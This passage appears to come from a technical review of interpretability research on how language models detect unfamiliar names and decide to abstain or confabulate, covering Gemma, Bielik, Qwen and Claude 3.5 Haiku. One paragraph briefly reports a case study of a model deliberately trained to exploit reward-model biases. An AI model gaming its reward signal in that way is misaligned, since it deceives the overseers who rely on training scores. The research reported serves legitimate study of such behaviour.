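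To remove the feature's direction $d$, they changed every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^\top d$$

Here $d$ is a unit row vector. The subtraction removes the part of each component's output that points along $d$. Abstentions fell sharply after this removal, so the model must normally use something in this direction when it abstains. The steering result is therefore not just an effect of adding a large vector.

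The strength of steering still affects the outcome. Without steering, the chat model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to it. At strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find anything about him. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player.

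Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already declined most of the questions about unknown names, so there was plenty of room for a reduction. Network B would behave like Llama, because strengthening familiarity on an invented name turns both signals on, and B then abstains.

The comparison isn't conclusive, because a single feature may capture only part of how a model represents a familiar name, and because the weight change removed only the unknown-entity direction. A direct test for network A would be to remove the known-entity direction and check whether the model began to abstain on famous names.

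The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. In Gemma 2 2B, one attention head in layer 18 and another in layer 20 retrieve facts about a named entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer 18 head raises the scores of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased that attention.

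Ferrando and colleagues compared the average change in attention across later heads with the effects of ten random features. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the random features did in Gemma 2 2B, all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, and only one in Gemma 2 9B. In the 9B model, the second-best unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of them did.

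This effect on recall may explain why a base model has such a feature. A base model rarely needs to apologize for not knowing something, but it might predict text about an unfamiliar person better if it doesn't retrieve facts about someone with a similar name. A model with no facts about a player can still give a typical birthplace, so reduced recall is not the same as abstaining.

The features had a weaker effect when the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B directly, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature on known names made "yes" less likely, and strengthening the known-entity feature on unknown names made it slightly more likely. The model's answers about what it knows are therefore a poor guide to its internal signal.

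Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, associated with wrong answers, in the chat version of the original Gemma 2B at the last token before the reply. They excluded abstentions and compared each feature's average activity before correct and incorrect answers, accounting for variation within each group. The best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active in passages about missing information, such as a report of a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The model thus had some internal indication that its answer might be wrong, but it answered anyway. The experiment did not test whether strengthening the feature would make the model abstain.

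### Familiarity without abstention

Ferrando and colleagues treated familiarity as all or nothing, discarding names about which the model got exactly one attribute right. They also studied models that abstain. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) instead tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish assistant model, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It used names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category.

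A probe at the last token of the question distinguished famous athletes from obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. Both groups of names were real, so the probe was not just detecting made-up strings. Probes also distinguished obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.913. Both of these groups should be about equally unfamiliar to the models, so the probed activations probably also reflect how natural a name looks.

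A measure that needs no labelled examples to compute did nearly as well. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in an MLP sublayer, its share of the total squared activity is $p_i = a_i^2 / \sum_j a_j^2$. The sum $\sum_i p_i^2$ is higher when activity is concentrated in fewer neurons. Brzezinka separated famous from invented athletes with AUROCs of 0.946 to 0.984, using either this sum or a similar measure based on entropy. As in image classifiers, unfamiliarity changes the overall pattern of activity as well as individual features.

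Despite these clear signals, the Bielik models almost never abstained. Of the four models' 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. A network can therefore register that a name is unfamiliar and still confabulate. This is a counterexample to the idea that assistants abstain by default whenever a name is unfamiliar.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, extended the work to twelve models from four families and to 1,440 Polish names. Of these, 240 were invented and 1,200 were real, divided evenly among ten levels of popularity, measured by page views on Polish Wikipedia. Brzezinka tested whether a probe for real names would give higher scores to more popular ones. The table reports the rank correlation between popularity and probe score, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

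| Family | Correlation of probe score with popularity | AUROC for real or invented name, largest model | Abstentions in 400 answers about invented names, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.934 | 0 |
| PLLuM | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.903 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.09 | 0.871 | 246 |
| Qwen3 | about 0 to 0.11 | 0.859 | 0 |

All four families distinguish real names from invented ones, but familiarity clearly tracks popularity only in Bielik and PLLuM, which had extra training on Polish text. Size does not explain the difference, since the correlation was 0.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.11 in one eight times larger. PLLuM's developers continued pretraining existing models in Polish, so the resulting models can be compared with the originals. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in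 its PLLuM descendant. This is good evidence that the familiarity signal depends on the text a network was trained on, although four families are a small sample and page views are only a rough measure of how often a name appeared in training.

Part of the probes' success could come from spelling. A classifier that used only short sequences of letters in the names reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for the probes. The activations add information, but less than the probes' scores alone suggest.

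Only Gemma-4 abstained, even though its familiarity signal was among the least graded. It declined 52 to 64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time on cities. Brzezinka interprets this as caution about biographies on top of the familiarity signal. If so, whether a model abstains depends on what post-training has taught it to do with the signal, which can differ by type of question.

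### Steering Gemma-4 and a separate refusal direction

Brzezinka then tested whether the signal could control abstention in Gemma-4-12B. These experiments used the famous, obscure and invented athletes from the Bielik study. The familiarity direction $d$ was the average activation at layer 30 for famous names minus the average for the other two groups, scaled to length 1. During generation, Brzezinka changed the activations $h$ at every token position in that layer:

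$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}\,d$$

The model's vectors have 3,840 numbers, so $\alpha = 8$ adds a vector about 13% as long as the activation, and $\alpha = -24$ adds one about 39% as long. Both are far smaller than the vectors Ferrando and colleagues added.

Applying the familiarity direction at strength $\alpha = -24$ raised the model's refusal rate for famous athletes from 0.24 to 1.00. At $\alpha = 8$, the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes fell from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Random directions of equal length never produced a refusal in Polish. They garbled every output at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, whereas the familiarity direction triggered none of the automatic checks for garbled text.

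The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 had little effect on abstention, but moving along Brzezinka's direction in Gemma-4 eliminated abstention. This could be because Brzezinka's direction is a difference between two averages, so moving towards the famous names also means moving away from the unfamiliar ones. In the toy model, this would raise $k$ and lower $u$ together, and both networks would answer. The experiment shows that familiarity can strongly influence abstention in Gemma-4, but it can't show which behaviour is the default.

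A second direction, at layer 44, is more closely related to the decision to answer or refuse. Brzezinka calculated it using only obscure and invented names, by subtracting the average activation when the model answered from the average when it refused. It is nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14). Steering the model along this second direction, away from refusal, reduced the refusal rate on unfamiliar names from 0.73 to 0.36. Layer 30 had already processed the prompt as usual, so the intervention changed how the model responded to unfamiliarity without changing the earlier familiarity signal.

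Registering unfamiliarity and deciding to abstain appear to be separate steps. Among the unfamiliar names, the score from the middle layers hardly predicted which ones the model would refuse (AUROC about 0.6), while probes in late layers reached 0.96 to 0.98. Something besides familiarity must therefore contribute to the decision. A network could have the first step without the second, which would explain how Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 can distinguish invented names but never decline to answer questions about them. Brzezinka did not test whether steering could make those models abstain.

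But the late direction is not a complete switch for abstaining. Steering towards refusal had no effect on famous names, and it raised the already high refusal rate on unfamiliar ones by only 0.05 to 0.07. The evidence also comes from one model and 126 athletes, and Brzezinka tested both directions on the same names used to calculate them. The steering shows that these directions can control abstention, but because it acted on every token of the prompt and reply, it does not show that the model normally uses them to decide whether to abstain.

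### Familiarity across languages

If the signal concerns the person or place named, it should survive a change in the language of the question. Brzezinka tested this in Bielik and Gemma-4 by replacing the Polish for "Who is" with English and leaving the name unchanged. Probes trained in one language kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC in the other. Because this test reused names from the probes' training, Brzezinka repeated it with new ones. Bielik's probes still kept 98 to 100%, but Gemma-4's kept only 74 to 93%, so some of the apparent transfer between languages in Gemma-4 had depended on the repeated names.

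In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) translated whole questions. Their main dataset paired questions such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" with false-premise versions such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" They trained probes to tell the two apart in eight languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred between languages worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19, and the middle or upper-middle layers were also best in the other models. Even at the best layers, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English but 79% in Khmer, for which models have much less training text. Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when applied to other languages.

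Xiao and colleagues improved transfer between languages by shifting one language's activations so that their average matched another's. A linear map between the two nearly closed the remaining gap. Google and ChatGPT are both familiar names, so the false-premise probes must have used more than the familiarity of each name. The researchers also tested names directly, with questions about real and non-existent entities in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. A linear analysis across all five languages again found a common axis separating the real entities from the non-existent ones.

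The models did not make full use of this information in their replies. On false-premise questions in Vietnamese, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 20%, but it scored 44% when the prompt warned that the premise might be false. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that the model already represented the distinction but had failed to act on it. However, they gave the warning only on false-premise questions, so a model that challenged every premise after a warning would also have improved.

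## The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Bielik and Qwen3 detect unfamiliar names but answer anyway. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, often declines instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it declines, using attribution graphs built from a dictionary of 30 million features. They concluded that in conversation the model declines by default and answers only when something familiar suppresses that default.

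### Two replies about an invented athlete

Lindsey and colleagues first gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the labels that mark a conversation between a human and an assistant. Haiku completed it with "pickleball" and described the game. Guessing a sport is a reasonable prediction here, because a sentence like this usually ends with the name of one. They then asked Haiku, as a user talking to the assistant, which sport Batkin plays, and requested a one-word answer. Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

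The same trained network produced both replies, so its tendency to abstain depends on the kind of text it is continuing. Lindsey and colleagues got the pickleball reply by testing the finished model with the conversation labels removed, so the reply does not show how Haiku behaved before post-training.

Their graph for the apology traces back from its first token, "I". Two pathways compete to determine that token. In one, features related to sport activate features that raise the scores of sports' names. In the other, a group of "can't answer" features raises the score of "I". The second pathway is much stronger here, and "I" has a probability of 99.7%.

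The "can't answer" features are active in text where an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks the information to respond. In the Batkin graph, two groups of features activate them. The first group responds to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, and its direct effect on the "can't answer" features is the main evidence that abstaining is the default. The second group, the "unknown name" features, receives input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a feature for first names in general, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model treats any name as unknown until something suppresses the "unknown name" features.

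The label "unknown name" is less certain than "can't answer". The features it describes are active on last names generally, and the researchers chose the label because of the features' position in the circuit.

### How a famous name suppresses the apology

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball" with 99.9% probability. The "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker than they had been for Batkin. Features specific to Jordan inhibited them directly and also activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which further inhibited the "can't answer" features. This group responds to questions about people and things the assistant is likely to know. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to the known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

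Jordan's name also helps to select the answer. Features tied to Jordan promote "basketball", as does a general pathway that favours naming some sport whenever the question contains the word "sport". For Batkin, only the general pathway is available. If the model fails to apologise, this pathway still favours naming a sport, but the model has no information about which one, so it confabulates.

The word "sport" therefore pushes Haiku towards an answer and the conversation format pushes it towards an apology, whether or not the name is familiar. A positive connection from the conversation features to the "can't answer" features is evidence that Haiku abstains by default, but does not establish it, because the connection might be too weak to produce an apology unless the "unknown name" features are also active.

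### Interventions in both directions

Because the graphs describe a replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit in Haiku itself. They strengthened a group of features by setting its activity to a large positive multiple of a reference level, or inhibited it by setting its activity to a negative multiple. They chose the labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. The table gives the outcomes reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

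| Name in question | Features changed | Strength | Some likely outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Start of an apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, start of an apology 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20× | Chess 88%, soccer 2%, start of an apology 1% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball 99.9% |
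| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20× | Start of an apology 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20× | Basketball 99% |

All three interventions on the Batkin question replaced the apology with an invented sport, usually chess. This is strong evidence that the features influence whether Haiku abstains. The results for Jordan are less clear. Strengthening the "can't answer" features made an apology the most likely reply, but basketball still had about a third of the probability. Inhibiting the "known answer" features eliminated basketball but didn't produce the apology that Batkin's name had. The user had asked for one word, so the reply "Underspecified" could be an abstention, but "Playoffs" could not.

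Strengthening the "unknown name" features had almost no effect on the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues could not strengthen them enough to make the model decline to answer without breaking it. The corresponding intervention did work in Gemma 2.

Do these results show which behaviour is the default? The toy networks, with their familiarity signal $k$ and unfamiliarity signal $u$, help to answer this. Setting $b = 3$ in the general formula gives

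$$s = -k + 3u$$

When both signals are absent, this network's score is 0, below the threshold of 1, so it answers by default. On ordinary questions, it still abstains for an invented name (score 3) and answers for a famous one (score −1). The interventions on familiarity would also give results much like Haiku's. Raising $k$ to 5 for an invented name lowers the score to −2, so the network answers. Lowering $k$ to −20 for a famous name raises the score to 20, so it stops answering. Lowering $u$ to −20 for an invented name lowers the score to −60, so it answers.

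The large multiples used in these interventions overwhelm the constant term, which determines the default, so a network that answers by default could reproduce most of the table. Setting both the "known" and "unknown" features to exactly zero would be a better test, but none of the interventions does this.

The failed intervention on Jordan is more informative. Raising $u$ to 20 for a famous name gives the $b = 3$ network a score of 59, so it would abstain, but Haiku kept answering. Network A, which abstains by default and ignores $u$, would also have kept answering. This result, which Lindsey and colleagues found unexpected, is thus the one that best fits their account. However, when they inhibited the "unknown name" features for Batkin, Haiku named a sport, which network A would not have done. Perhaps Jordan's own features block the path from "unknown name" to "can't answer". The "can't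 answer" features stayed at about 8% of their Batkin level even while the researchers drove the "unknown name" features at 20 times the reference. The "unknown name" label may also be wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues needed strengths that were high compared with the features' natural activity. They take this as a sign that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism.

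### Batson, Karpathy and the misfire

The Batkin confabulations occurred because researchers had altered the model. To study one that arises naturally, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by a given researcher. They began with Josh Batson, a co-author of their study. Haiku apologised and said it had no reliable information about a specific paper. The circuit resembled the one for Batkin. The conversation format and two features that seemed to represent unknown names drove the "can't answer" features, and none of the "known answer" features was active.

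Strengthening the "known answer" features changed the reply gradually. At five times the reference level, Haiku dropped the apology and described Batson as a researcher with several papers, but it still declined to give a title, the one thing the user had asked for. At 15 times, it described an American author whose famous works included "The Batson Principle", on ethical decision-making in business. The gradual change is further evidence that these features affect the decision to abstain. They are not the only influence, though, because Haiku still abstained at the lower strength, when the "can't answer" features had fallen to at most 10% of the reference level.

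Haiku made the natural error when the researchers asked about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the apology, even though the model did not know the answer. A famous deep learning paper was then a plausible guess, since Karpathy works in that field. When the researchers inhibited the "known" features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to answer.

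Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a "misfire" of the "known answer" circuit. It adds that such misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Karpathy is a poor example of that, because Haiku went on to correct itself in the same reply. It explained that the first paper was mainly other people's work and offered "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. Since the model could produce a correct answer, its first answer was not a confabulation under the strict definition by Kim and colleagues. After the inhibition, Haiku described Karpathy as the author of numerous influential papers and asked which field the user had in mind, which was not a plain admission of ignorance either.

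The inhibition experiment is also weaker evidence for a misfire than it first appears. Strongly inhibiting the "known answer" features stopped Haiku from answering correctly about Jordan, so it might also discourage an answer about Karpathy even if those features had not caused the error. A more specific test would be to set them to zero and see whether that alone restored the apology. Another would be to check whether their activity predicts errors across many researchers' names. The published percentages give some reason to doubt that it does. If the percentages share a scale, the "known answer" group was more active for Batkin, at 28% of its Jordan level, than for Karpathy, at no more than 16%, yet Haiku declined to answer about Batkin. The group's total activity would then not explain why Haiku answered about Karpathy but not Batkin, although particular features within the group still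 might.

Lindsey and colleagues claim only that misfires of the circuit explain some confabulations. This explanation requires that the model would otherwise have abstained, so it does not extend to models such as Bielik. Even in Haiku, the researchers are unsure how much the circuit reflects the model's actual knowledge. It might reflect only how likely the model is to have information about the person or thing named.

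### How much the graphs capture

These four names illustrate a mechanism but don't establish how often Haiku uses it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. They describe the examples as existence proofs and say the selection is biased by what their tools can detect.

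Some of their interventions test a graph more independently than others. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the resulting changes in other features must match the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from an apology to chess. Ameisen and colleagues, who describe the method, typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which also leaves some room for selecting favorable results.

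Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones. The conversation format connects directly to "can't answer", while the route from Jordan's name through the "known answer" features to the final token has more steps at which the two models could differ.

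Because the graphs do not explain attention patterns, Ameisen and colleagues found them nearly useless in some cases. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. If unfamiliar names reduce attention in Haiku as they do in Gemma 2, the graphs for Batkin and Batson would not show it.

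### A default that post-training installed

Even if Lindsey and colleagues are right that Haiku abstains by default in conversation, it does not follow that abstaining is the behaviour a network acquires most easily. They describe confabulation as in some sense the "natural" behaviour, which fine-tuning mitigates, and they were looking for circuits that prevent it. Anthropic likewise attributes the tendency to guess to pretraining, and Claude's ability to decline to later training against hallucination. The default is what the finished model does in a conversation when nothing suppresses its "can't answer" features, so it does not show what the model would have done without that later training.

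Two other case studies by Lindsey and colleagues make it plausible that post-training connected the conversation format to "can't answer". In one, Anthropic had deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are networks that score a model's outputs during training. Features for those biases were active in every conversation between a human and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant, and they received direct input from features for the conversation format. The researchers think fine-tuning probably created this link because tying the behaviour to the assistant's role was the simplest mechanism available. Training that rewards abstention could tie "can't answer" features to the same role.

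The other case study concerns safety refusals. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, were active mostly in text resembling pretraining data. They fed into more general "harmful request" features, which were active mostly in conversations. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of harm and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal. Ferrando and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about abstention in Gemma 2.

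This history best fits the mixed account, in which post-training added the tendency to apologise by default. On this view, the account of abstaining as a default that takes little computation describes how Haiku behaves in conversation, but not where that behaviour came from.

The circuit suggests one way abstention could be simple. If pretraining has already produced features for familiar people, post-training needs to add only a constant push towards declining and some inhibitory connections, without teaching the model to recognise each unknown name separately. But the graphs do not show how many training examples Haiku needed to acquire these connections, or how many other components take part. Comparing graphs from before and after post-training would show more directly what post-training added.

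### Replications on open models

Other researchers can't trace this circuit in Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they can apply the method to open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reported on several such efforts, which used models including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. These efforts replicated many of the original findings. For example, Gemma 2 2B finds the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by using features for Texas. The group does not include the "can't answer" circuit among its examples, and notes that the behaviours studied in small models have often been less interesting than those in Haiku. It also stresses that finding a general rule requires comparing the graphs the method produces for many prompts.

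*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a closer attempt that reuses the names Jordan and Batkin. It tests the base version of Gemma on unfinished sentences. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. For Batkin, its first choice was golf, at 12.1%, and it showed no sign of declining by default. This agrees with Haiku's pickleball reply, which also came from an unfinished sentence.

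The author then took 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. At twice their normal strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely completion. At five times their normal strength, the output broke down. The experiment resembles the one on Haiku but tests something different, because the added features carried information about Jordan. The Gemma base model, which had not apologized to begin with, gave Jordan's sport because of that information. In Haiku, the "known answer" features were general, and strengthening them removed an apology, after which the model named a sport that the features had not specified.

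Deleting features from Gemma gave no support for a compact familiarity circuit. Deleting all 4,697 Jordan features lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but deleting the same number of random features lowered it by about 29. A set of 106 features was active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of their invented counterparts, and deleting those had less effect than deleting 535 random ones. Familiarity may be more widely distributed in Gemma than in Haiku, or the results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of transcoder. The post covers only a few names and one small base model, so it cannot show whether the chat version of Gemma has a circuit like Haiku's.

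Evidence from a small assistant model suggests that abstaining is not a general default. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 153 questions about obscure facts that had probably appeared in its training data, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got about two thirds of them wrong and never abstained. Kazei describes its confabulations as the ordinary process of attempting an answer, carried out without the necessary fact. A larger Qwen3 model also never abstained when asked about invented names in Brzezinka's tests. The familiarity of the Academy Awards could have suppressed a default of abstaining in Kazei's test, much as Karpathy's name may have done in Haiku, but familiarity cannot explain the result for invented names.

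## Models in which the push to answer comes first

Qwen3-1.7B's behaviour suggests that some assistants answer unless something stops them. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the mechanism in ten larger models and concluded that the components favouring an answer act first, while those favouring abstention act late and are often too weak to prevail. Kazei examined Qwen3-1.7B and two other small models. Both studies seem to contradict the account of Haiku, but part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured the choice between answering and abstaining.

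### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues studied assistant versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference at the end of the prompt, before it had produced any text. They compiled a list of 17 tokens that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know", and counted every other token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the best answering logit minus the best abstaining logit,

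$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

where $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ after the prompt $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of 17 tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ is the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose "The" has the highest logit of any answering token, at 14.0, and "I" has the highest of the 17, at 12.5. The margin is +1.5, so the model is about 4.5 times as likely to begin with "The" as with "I", and it counts as answering. If the logit of "I" rose to 16.0, the margin would be −2.0 and the model would count as abstaining. The sign of the margin agreed with the model's complete reply 97.6% of the time. In most of the exceptions, the model began as if to answer and then changed course.

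The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. The table gives the average error rates of the ten models.

| Benchmark | Why a question is unanswerable | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage does not contain the answer | 39% | 22% |
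| MuSiQue | A necessary document is missing | 10% | 42% |
| All three | | 27% | 29% |

The models answered 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. They also declined 29% of the answerable ones. On MuSiQue, declining answerable questions was by far the more common error, and Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of the questions for which it had all the documents. These models therefore have no general bias towards answering. If something pushes them towards an answer early on, something else often overrides it.

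Nguyen and colleagues also count some replies as failures to abstain that are not confabulations. Asked in KUQ whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, which is a reasonable opinion on an open question. In a SQuAD passage, many of Labour's key figures lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament. Asked whose key figures returned, Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not return, which corrects the false premise. Nguyen and colleagues also used no questions about invented names, so they did not test the situation in which Haiku abstained.

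### Finding a circuit with learned gates

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can divide the margin among the model's components:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

Here $v_k(x)$ is the amount that attention head or MLP sublayer $k$ adds directly to the margin, and $\kappa(x)$ covers the few terms that come from neither. A positive $v_k$ favours answering. When Llama 3.2 3B answered the question about multiple sclerosis, the MLP sublayer in layer 19 contributed +8.27, more than the final margin of +7.94. The MLP sublayer in layer 27 contributed −2.73, which was not enough to reverse the decision.

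To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues selected 72 to 87 candidates in each model and gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They trained only the gates, not the model's weights, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. A gate that makes no difference to the training goal follows the pressure. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open.

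The two groups together form the commit-abstain circuit. It contains between 2.0% (16 components) of the attention heads and MLP sublayers in Gemma 3 12B and 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B, with a median of 5.2%. Starting with four times as many candidates in three of the models added at most three components, so the small number of candidates does not explain the circuit's small size.

These components carry information about when a model should abstain. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit's contributions to make that decision, and it was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. A classifier that used the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin.

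One of two pieces of evidence that answering comes first is a running total of the contributions through the layers. Through the first 80% of the network's depth, the total moved towards an answer even on questions the model went on to decline correctly, and then it dropped sharply. On questions the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the depth and then fell.

The other part is a count of components. In every model, commitment-promoting components outnumber abstention-promoting ones in the first 60, 70 and 80% of the layers, though often by a small margin. Nguyen and colleagues write that the ratio exceeds two in all ten models at 60 to 70% of the depth, but in their figures for each model it does so in only four. In Gemma 3 4B, the average abstention-promoting component is deeper than the average commitment-promoting one by just 2% of the network's depth.

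### What the gates measure

The names of the two groups are misleading. Gate training rewards a component for contributing more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, regardless of whether either contribution is positive or negative. The table shows the result for three components.

| Average contribution, answerable | Average contribution, unanswerable | Difference | Label |
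|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | Irrelevant |

The component in the top row pushes hard towards abstention when a question is unanswerable and only slightly otherwise, as a gate for abstaining should, yet the rule labels it commitment-promoting. The middle row uses numbers from Nguyen and colleagues, who point out that a component can count as abstention-promoting even if it pushes towards an answer on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Such a component makes the model worse at deciding when to abstain.

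This explains a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of test questions and switched the other way on only 3.4%. The AUROC of the margin fell by an average of 0.17, and in Qwen 3.5 4B it fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than chance. The researchers conclude that these components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. That description fits better than "commitment-promoting", since abstention also depends on these components.

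Removing the abstention-promoting components also made models answer more often on average: 17.1% of questions switched to answering and 7.8% to abstaining. But Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini account for the whole difference. In the other eight models, an average of 9.2% of questions switched to answering and 9.5% to abstaining.

The bottom row of the table matters most for the question of defaults. A component that favours abstention equally on every question has a difference of zero, so the gates mark it as irrelevant. The default that Lindsey and colleagues describe in Haiku is this kind of push, because the conversation format activates the "can't answer" features whatever the user asks. In the toy network A, whose abstain score was $3 - 4k$, the gates could detect the term $-4k$ but not the constant 3. The count of components therefore cannot show whether a model answers or abstains by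 default.

The removals provide more direct evidence on that question. A model that loses the components that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions and then mostly answers resembles network B, which answers when its signals are absent. This is some evidence that most of the ten models answer by default. It would be stronger if the researchers had reported how often removing random components also turned abstentions into answers, but their comparison with random removals is of the AUROC.

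### Amplifying each group

Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied each group's outputs by a factor $\alpha$. For factors up to 3, the two groups had almost equal and opposite effects. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 21% and raised unsupported answers from 30% to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42% and reduced unsupported answers from 30% to 20%.

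When the researchers amplified the components by a factor of 1,000, the effects were no longer symmetrical. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones did not eliminate unsupported answers, which returned to about their original rate in eight of the ten models. The researchers explain that each layer rescales its input, so a vector multiplied by 1,000 outweighs everything else and the next layer responds to that vector alone. They infer that the commitment-promoting components can produce an answer by themselves, while the abstention-promoting ones can only correct a decision already under way.

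A simpler explanation is the way the margin counts tokens. If a model has lost nearly all information about the question, its top-ranked token will be whichever one the amplified vector happens to point to. The margin counts this as abstaining only if the token is on a list of 17, and as answering otherwise, even if the token begins gibberish. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and a random winner, a broken model would appear to abstain about once in 9,000 attempts and to answer the rest of the time. The researchers varied the list from 8 to 36 tokens with little effect on their results, but even 36 tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary. The 97.6% agreement between the margin and the full reply was measured on unaltered models, so it may not hold for altered ones.

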